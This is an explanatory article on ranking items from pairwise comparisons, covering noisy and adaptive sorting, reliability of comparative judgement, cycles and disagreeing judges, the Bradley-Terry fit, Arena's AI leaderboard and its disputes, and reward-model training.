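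The method inserts the items one at a time into a list that is already nearly in order. Since no item is likely to be far from its place, each insertion only requires local rearrangement. The result concerns the number of comparisons and does not provide a practical program. If judges are right 75% of the time, the bound on the computing time is N raised to some multiple of 256.

Random pairs work much less well under the same assumption. Two items can only be told apart by comparing them directly or with items ranked between them, because both have the same chance of beating any other item. With 20 random comparisons per item among 1,000, an item meets on average one opponent from any stretch of 50 places. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) accordingly guarantees only that, with m random comparisons, the largest misplacement is at most of order N²/m places,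 apart from logarithmic factors.

If judges can compare the same pair repeatedly and make independent errors, the exact order becomes possible. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found how many comparisons the best adaptive method needs when each answer is wrong with probability p:

m ≈ [1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p))] × N log₂ N

I(p) is the information in one answer, in bits. The first term accounts for the comparisons needed to find roughly where each item belongs, and the second for those needed to make sure neighbours are in the right order.

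If 25% of answers are wrong, each answer provides 0.189 bits, so the first term is 5.30. The second is 1 / (0.5 × log₂ 3) = 1.26, and the sum is 6.56. Multiplying this by N log₂ N, which is 9,966 for 1,000 items, gives about 65,000 comparisons, or 131 per item, since each comparison involves two items. For a million items it would be 262 per item. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large collections, so the figure for 1,000 items is approximate.

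With a schedule fixed in advance, judges would have to compare every pair 33 times, or about 16 million comparisons in total, to order neighbouring items with about one expected mistake. Adaptive pairing needs roughly 250 times fewer comparisons because it soon stops comparing items that are far apart in the order.

### When some pairs are much harder than others

Real judges are less accurate when two items are closer in rating. Among 1,000 comments spread evenly over 1,000 Elo points, for example, they would pick the better of two neighbours only 50.14% of the time. By Gu and Xu's second term, ordering two neighbours takes about 13 comparisons at 75% accuracy, but about 420,000 at 50.14% if judges compare the two only with each other.

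A single near-tie can therefore use up most of the comparisons. Suppose judges can tell 998 of 1,000 items from their closest rivals 75% of the time, but would split 51 to 49 on the remaining two. In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the margin over 50%, so those two items would need more comparisons than all the others together. If the order of near-equal items doesn't matter, the researcher should limit the comparisons per item and report the remaining close pairs as tied.

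### Items with known features

A researcher who knows how the items are related may need far fewer comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak (*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, 2011) assume that every item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and that a judge ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. With d = 2, the items could be songs on a map of tempo and loudness, and the ideal point would be a listener's favourite combination of the two.

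Each answer shows which of two songs is closer to the ideal point, which rules out every location closer to the other song. For N songs on a d-dimensional map, the number of possible orders grows only as N²ᵈ, instead of N!. For 1,000 songs on a two-dimensional map, identifying the order takes about 37 bits, compared with 8,530 for an arbitrary order.

Jamieson and Nowak's method adds items in random order and asks for a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. After k items, the chance that a given comparison is still undetermined falls roughly as 1/k², so the average number of comparisons grows only as d log N. If the pairs were chosen at random instead, comparing even half of all pairs would give at most a 25% chance of identifying the complete order of items on a two-dimensional map.

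These results assume that judges make no mistakes and that the map is right. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version that tolerates more error on people's judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. With a two-dimensional map, it used 14.5% of the pairs, and its order didn't match people's answers on 31% of pairs. The map itself didn't match on 23%, so most of the error came from the map, not from skipping comparisons. For qualities such as toxicity or humour, a good enough map may be harder to get than the comparisons.

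The features can also be measurements whose importance is unknown, such as the number of insults in a comment. The task is then to learn d weights, one for each feature, instead of N scores, one for each item. Kadıoğlu and colleagues prove that order d × N × (log N)³ random comparisons are enough. With ten features and 1,000 items, that expression is about 3.3 million, more than six times the number of pairs. The factor of N probably comes from the method of proof, since the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of items.

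### Scores with no fixed range

Adaptive pairing also reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn scores, as well as rankings. In *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (January 2026), Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues proved that order N log N adaptive comparisons can be enough to learn scores that predict what a judge would pick from any subset of the items, not just from pairs, while any schedule fixed in advance needs at least order N² log N.

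The difference arises because the range of scores is assumed to have no limit. In the hardest case, the items form hidden couples, and each couple is far better than the one below it. Only comparisons within a couple reveal anything about its two scores. With 1,000 items, only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs are couples, so about one random comparison in 1,000 is useful. An adaptive method can first sort the items roughly and then compare those with similar scores.

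The result is consistent with the linear and log-linear rates for random pairs, which assume a fixed range of ratings. If 1,000 items are spread evenly over 1,000 Elo points, a random comparison gives about 0.13 units of information, just over half the maximum. In that case, adaptive pairing can roughly halve the number of comparisons needed for a given standard error, but it cannot reduce that number by a factor of N.

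### Inflated reliability

Education researchers have found that adaptive pairing can make scores look more reliable than they are. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated random data, for which the true reliability is zero, and obtained values above 0.8 for SSR, the reliability estimate based on standard errors.

For example, suppose the judges toss coins. After a few rounds, some items have won every time by luck. The software then pairs them mostly with other lucky items, and beating a high-scoring opponent raises an item's estimated score even further. Lucky and unlucky items rarely meet, so few results bring their scores back together. The estimated scores spread out, but their standard errors stay small because every match appears close, so SSR rises. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that the usual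 penalties on extreme scores do not correct this bias, and that Swiss tournaments also cause it.

Comparing the results of two separate teams of judges is a safer test. Kimbell reports two studies of mathematics work in which the teams' rank orders correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR values of around 0.9. For a set of International Baccalaureate essays, SSR was 0.95 but the correlation was 0.64. Some of that gap may reflect different standards in the two teams, which SSR can miss even with random pairs. Each team needs its own adaptive session, because in a single session everyone's judgements influence which pairs each judge sees, even if the judges are split into two groups afterwards.

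The company that ran the Goldsmiths software responded with its own simulations of 100 items, run by Rangel-Smith and Lynch. According to Kimbell, they confirmed the inflation, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They also showed that with expert judges, whose scores spread very widely, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, with a minimum of 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for 2.5.

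Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 logits and 15 rounds seemed sensible, and that 1.9 logits was a realistic standard deviation for the scores. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. On those figures, the benefit is small. A gap of 1.5 logits gives at most 0.149 units of information per comparison, while random pairs would average about 0.125. At 2.5 logits, the maximum is 0.070, less than random pairing gives.

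In simulations with a gap of 1.5 logits, the SSR was 0.89 after 15 rounds and just over 0.9 after 20. The simple planning formula for random pairs, which is slightly optimistic, gives 0.87 and 0.90. For ordinary collections, random pairing is therefore nearly as efficient as choosing the pairs, and it makes reliability easier to check.

### The cost to judges

Adaptive pairing also makes a study harder to run. In the Goldsmiths system, a new round began only when every portfolio had been compared again, so one slow judge could delay the rest. With a planned schedule, each judge can receive a complete list at the start and work through it at any time. Updating the pairs only every few rounds reduces the waiting but uses older information.

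Close pairs are also harder to judge, which can make the work slower and more tiring. An even match provides 1.37 times as much information as one with a 200-point gap, so if judges need 40 seconds for the easier pair, the even match is a better use of their time only if it takes less than 55 seconds.

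## What do the scores mean when judges disagree or preferences run in circles?

If the researcher draws pairs at random, the scores rank items by how often a randomly chosen judge would prefer each one to another item chosen at random. Most judges share this ranking when they broadly agree, but when they disagree, it can differ from every judge's own ranking.

Judges' answers can conflict for three reasons. One is random error, as when a tired judge misreads a comment or two comments are too close to call. Another is lasting disagreement, where groups of judges have different ideas of what is toxic or funny and would give the same conflicting answers if asked again next week. The third is a cycle, in which most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. More comparisons average out random error, but they only measure lasting disagreements and cycles more precisely.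 The sample sizes worked out so far account only for random error.

### A cycle from consistent judges

Suppose three judges each have a clear order in mind and never make a mistake.

| Judge's order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Result | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 |

Each item wins three of its six comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. In fact, one item in each pair wins 67% of the time, and this would still be true with 300 judges of each kind. The fit would also give equal scores if every judge tossed a coin, so you can't tell a strong cycle from indifference from the scores alone.

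Counting circular answers in the data doesn't help much either. If judges toss coins, a quarter of fully compared triples come out circular. If a randomly chosen judge from the table answers each pair, the share rises only to a third. With c random comparisons per item, a large collection contains about c³/6 fully compared triples, or about 460 at 14 comparisons per item. More than 100 of them would be circular even if the items were all equally good. A researcher would need about 24 judgements on each of the table's three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting its cycle. A study that collects only a few judgements on each of thousands of texts can do that only for a few triples chosen in advance.

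### Two groups with opposite orders

Suppose that 60% of judges rank three items A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Judges will then pick A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores for A, B and C are 47, 0 and −47 Elo points.

Those scores suggest a mild preference for A, but no judge has one. Judges in the larger group would always pick A over C, and judges in the smaller group would always pick C. The order also depends on who took part. If the researcher had recruited the two groups in the opposite proportions, C would come first.

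The result is similar if the groups are less certain. If A leads B by 400 points in the larger group and trails by 400 in the smaller one, judges pick A in about 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 91% + 0.4 × 9%). The pooled gap is 57 points, less than the 80-point weighted average of the two groups' gaps. Another 10,000 comparisons would narrow the error bars around 57 without moving the estimate closer to either group's gap.

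Narimanzadeh and colleagues did not simulate lasting splits of this kind. They assume that opinions of an item cluster around a single peak and that the average is a meaningful target, though they acknowledge that opinions can have several peaks.

If each judge makes only one comparison, the data cannot be used to tell a population with no preference from one divided evenly between strong opposing preferences, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to human feedback. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per judge can be enough.

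In the 60–40 example, suppose each judge compares A with B and then B with C. In the divided population, 60% pick A and then B, 40% pick B and then C, and nobody picks A and then C, or B both times. If instead all judges slightly favoured the order A, B, C, and each answer independently had a 60% chance of following it, 48% would give one of those mixed pairs of answers. To tell the two populations apart, the researcher has to record who gave each answer and have each judge compare several pairs.

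### A voting rule inside the fit

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, given unlimited data and random pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled judgements puts items in the same order as the Borda count. In this election method, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

The proof uses the fact that the fit matches each item's expected wins to its actual wins. When all items face the same opponents equally often, an item's expected share of wins rises with its score, so the item with the larger share must have the higher score. This holds even if the judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo.

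A Borda count measures how many judges prefer an item, but not how strongly. Suppose 30% of readers recognise a slur in a comment and rate the comment 90 out of 100 for toxicity, while everyone else rates it 15. All readers rate a typical comment 20. The comment with the slur averages 37.5, nearly twice the typical comment's rating. In comparisons, though, only 30% of judges pick it as more toxic, which puts it 147 Elo points below the typical comment.

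Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average opinion from comparisons alone. They also showed that pooled scores put the items in the right order if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every item, and independently from item to item. The slur doesn't meet that condition because readers disagree about it much more than about other comments.

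### An item that beats every other

An item that a majority prefers to each of the others is called a Condorcet winner. The conference paper *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) shows with a five-judge example that such an item need not get the highest Elo score. Two judges rank the items A, B, C from best to worst, and three rank them C, A, B.

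| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| C against A | C wins 3–2 |
| C against B | C wins 3–2 |
| A against B | A wins 5–0 |

C beats both rivals, but A has seven wins and C has only six. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts A first, about 53 points ahead of C. It predicts that 58% of judges will prefer A to C, although 60% prefer C.

Adding item B moves A into first place. Without B, C comes first because it beats A 3–2. Every judge ranks B directly below A, so B could be a slightly worse copy of A. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to items with many near-duplicates. A researcher scoring forum comments could start by removing repeated or lightly reworded ones.

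Judges can exploit the same weakness. If C's three supporters falsely claimed to prefer B to A, A would drop to four wins and C would come first with six.

Whether C should come first depends on what the scores are for. Three of the five judges rank C first and the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours widely acceptable items over items backed by a narrow majority, and its critics object that this rewards blandness.

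A researcher who wants the majority's choice can take a majority vote on each pair, then rank items by the number of pairs they win. That requires several judgements on every pair. Lanctot and colleagues propose a method that works even when some pairs have not been judged. It searches for scores whose order contradicts as few judgements as possible, using a smooth approximation of that count so that a computer can adjust the scores gradually. They prove that the best scores under this approximation always put a Condorcet winner first, if there is one.

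Finding those best scores is harder than fitting the Bradley-Terry model, because the search can get stuck before reaching them. The method was tested on thousands of sets of rankings, many from real elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method put it first in 92% to 100% of cases for sets of up to 500 items, depending on the size group, but in only 56% for larger sets. On results from the seven-player board game Diplomacy, the method at its best misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each unseen game, slightly fewer than the 8.34 for Elo scores.

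### Testing the model on real results

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Shange Tang, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets. Seven came from games and sports, and the eighth contained 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The basic test has three steps:

1. Split the results at random into two halves, and fit scores to the first half.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the second half, once on its own and once with the two players' scores from the first half as extra predictors.
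3. Check whether the extra predictors improve the fit by more than chance would allow. If the model is right, they should add nothing.

The researchers rejected the model on all eight datasets. If the model were true, the chance of seeing such a result would be 1 in 1,000 or less. The basic test had not rejected the model for Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, so for those they used different extra predictors that can detect cycles. Trying a second test after the first finds nothing weakens the evidence somewhat, but another test, using the players' running Elo scores, also rejected the model on both datasets.

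For texts and images, these rejections are less worrying than they look. The tested model assumes fixed scores, and Tang and colleagues found signs that players' strengths change over time, whereas a text's quality stays the same. A test with more than a million results can also detect errors too small to matter.

Their second experiment measured how much the errors matter. They had several systems predict each result from the earlier ones and calculated the average log loss, which is 0.693 if every prediction is 50% and lower for better predictions. "Elo2k" gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The "pairwise" method estimates a separate win rate for each pair.

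| Dataset | Results per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

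Elo predicted better than Elo2k on five of the eight datasets. On Go and chess, Elo2k predicted slightly better than Elo but worse than TrueSkill, which also ranks players by a single score. Hearthstone was the only dataset where Elo2k beat every single-score system.

### How a false model can predict well

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total prediction loss into two parts:

total loss = model error + regret

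Model error is the loss that remains with the best fixed scores, chosen with hindsight. Regret is the extra loss from learning the scores along the way. A richer model has a smaller model error but more numbers to learn, so its regret is larger.

If Elo uses a suitable, shrinking K-factor, its average regret per comparison is at most a constant times √(N/m), where N is the number of items and m the number of comparisons. This bound holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false or the items change. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound but does not reduce model error.

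In their experiments, richer models typically predicted results less well than a single score per player when the dataset had fewer than about 1,000 results per player, or 2,000 if each result counts for both players. A study with 14 comparisons per text is far below that. With 1,000 texts, it would produce 7,000 answers, but the pairwise method would have to estimate 499,500 winning rates. A single score per text is therefore the sensible choice for sparse data, even if the model is wrong. A score can predict results well even if the judges do not share one scale.

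### What a wrong model recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit finds the scores whose predicted win percentages are closest to the real ones. Closeness is averaged over pairs, with more weight on pairs that judges compare more often.

They checked this on simulated data that they designed not to fit the model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores, relative to this closest fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted percentages fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. When the data followed the model, that error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

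Because pairs that are compared more often count for more, the choice of pairs can change the scores even when the judges' opinions stay the same. In the 60–40 example, 60% of judges prefer A to C. The fitted gap between A and C is 70 points if judges compare only those two, 94 if they compare all three pairs equally often, and 141 if they compare only A with B and B with C. If the model were true, the gap would be the same in all three cases.

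Uneven pairing can even reverse the order. Tang and colleagues constructed five items, A to E, in which a better item always does at least as well as a worse one against any opponent. B should rank above C, since it wins 60% of their comparisons. But the judges compare only four pairs:

| Pair | First item wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 99% |
| B against D | 70% |
| D against E | 51% |
| C against E | 99% |

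D and E look almost equal, so the model predicts that C, which nearly always beats E, would nearly always beat D too. C would actually beat D only 60% of the time. The fit places C about 640 points above B, and even unlimited data would not correct this. With 10,000 simulated results, the bootstrap intervals for B and C were far apart, so they did not reveal the problem.

Random pairing prevents this failure, but adaptive pairing does not, because it compares some pairs far more often than others. Random pairing ranks items by their average share of wins. That ranking is correct whenever better items do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent. The five-judge example breaks this condition, because C beats A but does worse than A against B.

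### Checking the fit on unseen answers

A simple check is to set aside a fifth of the comparisons, fit scores to the rest and predict the answers set aside. The log loss should be clearly below 0.693, the loss from predicting 50% every time. The predicted percentages should also match the results. For example, favourites given about a 75% chance should win about three-quarters of the time.

This check can miss both cycles and group disagreement. In the three-judge cycle, the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the items in each pair are listed in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the predictions look perfect. In the 60–40 example, the model predicts 57% for neighbours and 63% for A against C, but the true figure is 60% for both. Detecting an error of about 3 points takes nearly 900 unseen answers at that prediction level. Checking for cycles requires repeated judgements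 on chosen triples, and checking for group disagreement requires information about the judges.

### Comparing groups of judges

If the researcher knows which groups might disagree, such as native and non-native speakers, they can test this most clearly by fitting scores to each group separately and correlating them. Random error also lowers this correlation, so the researcher should compare it with the correlation between random halves of the same group. Suppose the random halves correlate at 0.8, and the two groups, with as many comparisons as each half, correlate at 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives an estimated correlation of 0.5 between the groups' underlying opinions, a large disagreement that pooled scores would not show.

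When the groups are unknown, researchers can look for them with a more flexible model. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) compares three models. The first uses one set of scores for all judges. The second lets some judges respond more strongly than others to the same score gaps, and the third also lets each judge depart from the common scores. If the third predicts unseen answers clearly better than the second, the judges probably differ in their opinions as well as in their care. However, the third model needs many more answers per judge.

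Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate both a score and a spread for each item, so that an item that divides judges gets a wide spread. This resembles Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each item. They tested it on pairs of chatbot replies that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without including the criterion in the model's input. The replies' average scores explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% for the harmlessness judgements alone, and 53% for the two combined. A low share suggests that the judges may be answering different questions.

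### Careless judges and dissenting judges

A careless judge's answers have little to do with the gap between the two items' scores. Liu and colleagues measure this by giving each judge a slope, t, in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (s(A) − s(B))))

A slope of 1 gives the usual formula. With a slope of 0.5, a judge comparing two items 200 points apart picks the higher-scoring one 64% of the time instead of 76%. A slope of zero means the judge picks at random, and a negative slope means the judge tends to pick the lower-scoring item. Liu and colleagues fit the slopes and scores together, leave out judges with too few answers, and then warn or exclude those whose slope is below a chosen threshold.

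A rougher version needs no special software. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 174 points, a typical judge picks the higher-scoring item in about 72% of random pairs, while a judge who is only guessing picks it in 50%. About 30 answers are usually enough to tell the two apart, if the researcher calculates the scores without the answers of the judge being tested.

Education researchers more often use a statistic called infit, which compares how much a judge's choices differ from the model's predictions with how much they should differ if the model is right. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies infit to test questions, explains that the expected value is 1 and that 1.2 means 20% more variation than the model predicts. With the same spread of scores, a judge who chose by tossing a coin would have an infit of about 1.8.

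Neither statistic distinguishes careless judges from dissenting ones. A careful judge who ranked everything in exactly the reverse order from everyone else would have a negative slope and an infit of about 2.6, worse than that of a judge who tossed a coin. In the 60–40 example, excluding judges with negative slopes would remove the entire minority and leave scores that look unanimous. *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which judges compared programming hints, kept its poorly fitting judges because they might hold different opinions from their peers.

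Screening judges is still useful. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found it important to screen outlying observers. The safest way to identify careless judges is to check whether their own answers are consistent. If each judge sees a few pairs twice, with the left and right items swapped, a judge who answers at random will contradict about half of their earlier answers, while one who simply disagrees with the other judges will repeat most of theirs. Repeated pairs showed the same difference among the experts in the sonar study.

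## How are such scores used to train and compare AI systems?

AI developers compare finished models by collecting thousands of pairwise judgements on each of a few hundred models. To train a model, they instead collect judgements on a huge number of responses, most of which appear in only one comparison.

### A few hundred models and millions of votes

Chatbot Arena, the voting site that replaced sequential Elo with a batch fit in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors can vote for one of two answers, a tie, or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. On 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Each vote compares two models, so this is about 43,000 comparisons per model. N ln N is about 2,600 for 427 models, so Arena has roughly 3,600 times that many votes.

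Ranking the best models on a leaderboard takes many votes because their scores are close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1520, and the model in fifteenth place had 1493. The number of votes needed to separate two models depends mainly on the gap between their scores and hardly at all on how many other models are on the list.

The table compares Arena's published intervals with those given by the standard-error formula. For even matches without ties, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±681/√c points after c comparisons. The published intervals come from a smaller leaderboard, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's September 2026 report of Arena's figures.

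| Date | Votes for the model | Published interval | 681/√c |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 179 | ±47 | ±50.9 |
| December 2025 | 1,111 | ±21 | ±20.4 |
| September 2026 | 2,906 | ±11 | ±12.6 |
| September 2026 | 27,189 | ±5 | ±4.1 |
| September 2026 | 72,099 | ±4 | ±2.5 |

The formula uses only the number of votes but comes close to the published intervals. Some published intervals are slightly narrower, probably because ties count as half a win, which makes the results vary less. At high vote counts the published intervals are wider, because uneven matches and uncertainty about the opponents' scores add to the error.

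### What a few points are worth

In the September figures, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 2 ± 6 points, so either model could be ahead. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take at least 230,000 votes for each model.

A lead of 2 points hardly matters, because by the Elo formula the leading model would win only 50.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead in November corresponds to winning 51% of the time. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena suggests as a cheaper model, costs about a tenth as much as the leading models and was 46 points behind the leader. Voters would still prefer its answer to the leader's about 43% of the time.

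### Private testing

The best-known criticism of the site is that large companies can test several variants of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025, and that academic laboratories had tested none.

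Choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen model is. If the variants are equally good, the best of 10 will score 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 50 will score 2.2 too high. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena disputed these estimates, replying that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By Arena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

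The standard-error formula supports Arena on how much of the gain comes from luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, or slightly less with ties. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, well above the standard error, so voters do prefer some variants to others. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. But new votes will not remove the part of the gain that comes from voters' preferences, and the variant Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes.

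Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had an error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Still, the experiment shows that identical models can rank several places apart, and a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained a better rank by luck.

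A second complaint is that some companies get far more data from Arena than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. It also said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience.

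Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI companies, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants in private. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, enough for an interval of about ±22 points. If it collected votes before its release, its score is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Arena also reweights votes when fitting the scores, to correct for showing some models more often than others. Without this correction, the choice of pairs can change the scores, because the Bradley-Terry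 model doesn't hold exactly.

### How two votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In an older public dataset from Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one and 45th in the other.

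Deleting two votes can change which model ranks first only if the top two were already practically tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes and loses a comparison that it had a 95% chance of winning. Deleting that loss raises its score by only about 0.2 points, while the standard error of the score is about 5 points. Similarly, deleting 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games is enough to change the top team.

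Intervals don't entirely remove the problem. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the bootstrap intervals showed a single best model, but removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead. The ranking was more robust on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Those questions may separate the models better than visitors' questions do, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so large gaps were more likely.

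### Style, position and language

People may vote for an answer because it is longer, friendlier or better formatted. In April 2025, after questions about Llama 4's result, Arena said that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

A batch fit can correct for such influences by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

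P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + b × d)))

Here d measures a difference that should not affect the score, and the fit estimates its influence, b, along with the scores. To correct for position, d is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right. If b = 0.2 and two models are equally good, the one on the left would get 55% of the votes, and the fit would attribute its lead to position.

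According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena had started turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating fit in 2026.

The same approach works for length if d is the difference in length between the answers, but this correction is harder to justify than one for position. A longer answer may be more useful because it covers more, and correcting for length would then remove some of the quality that the scores are supposed to measure.

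A single ranking may also hide differences between groups of voters. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers found five rankings that together accounted well for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for a single ranking.

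The 96% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a vote counts if any one of the five rankings fits it. A ranking and its reverse could together fit almost every vote, even if voters answered at random. Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. This would happen if the stronger model won 64% of the time on average, so it doesn't require any lasting disagreement. Testing the language rankings on votes left out of the fit would show more clearly how much language matters.

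Changes in voters' standards affect comparisons much less than they affect verdicts on single answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters alone cannot explain the trend. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Narimanzadeh and colleagues modelled this advantage of comparisons with personal thresholds.

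### Training a reward model

Developers also use comparisons to teach an AI model which responses people like. They first train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response y⁺ that a judge preferred, and the response y⁻ that the judge rejected. If r is the reward model's score, the standard loss, which Pukdee and colleagues set out, is:

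loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's choice, so minimising the total loss gives a maximum-likelihood fit. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores reversed, the probability falls to 31% and the loss rises to 1.17.

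Reward model training uses the same measure of surprise as the Elo update, 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down in proportion to 1 − p. An Elo update changes two stored scores, whereas training changes the network's weights, which also changes the scores of other responses.

In their 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and video games. They drew a parallel with Elo, because the difference between the rewards predicted for two clips gives the chance that a person will prefer one to the other, just as a difference in Elo ratings does for the result of a chess game.

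According to Pukdee and colleagues, the standard approach in 2026 is still to train a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the best known of these, a response's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before this training.

### Why the growth rule for separate items no longer applies

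Suppose developers collect 50,000 comparisons, each between two new responses to a new prompt. The comparison graph then consists of 50,000 separate pairs, so the data would be almost useless if every response had its own score.

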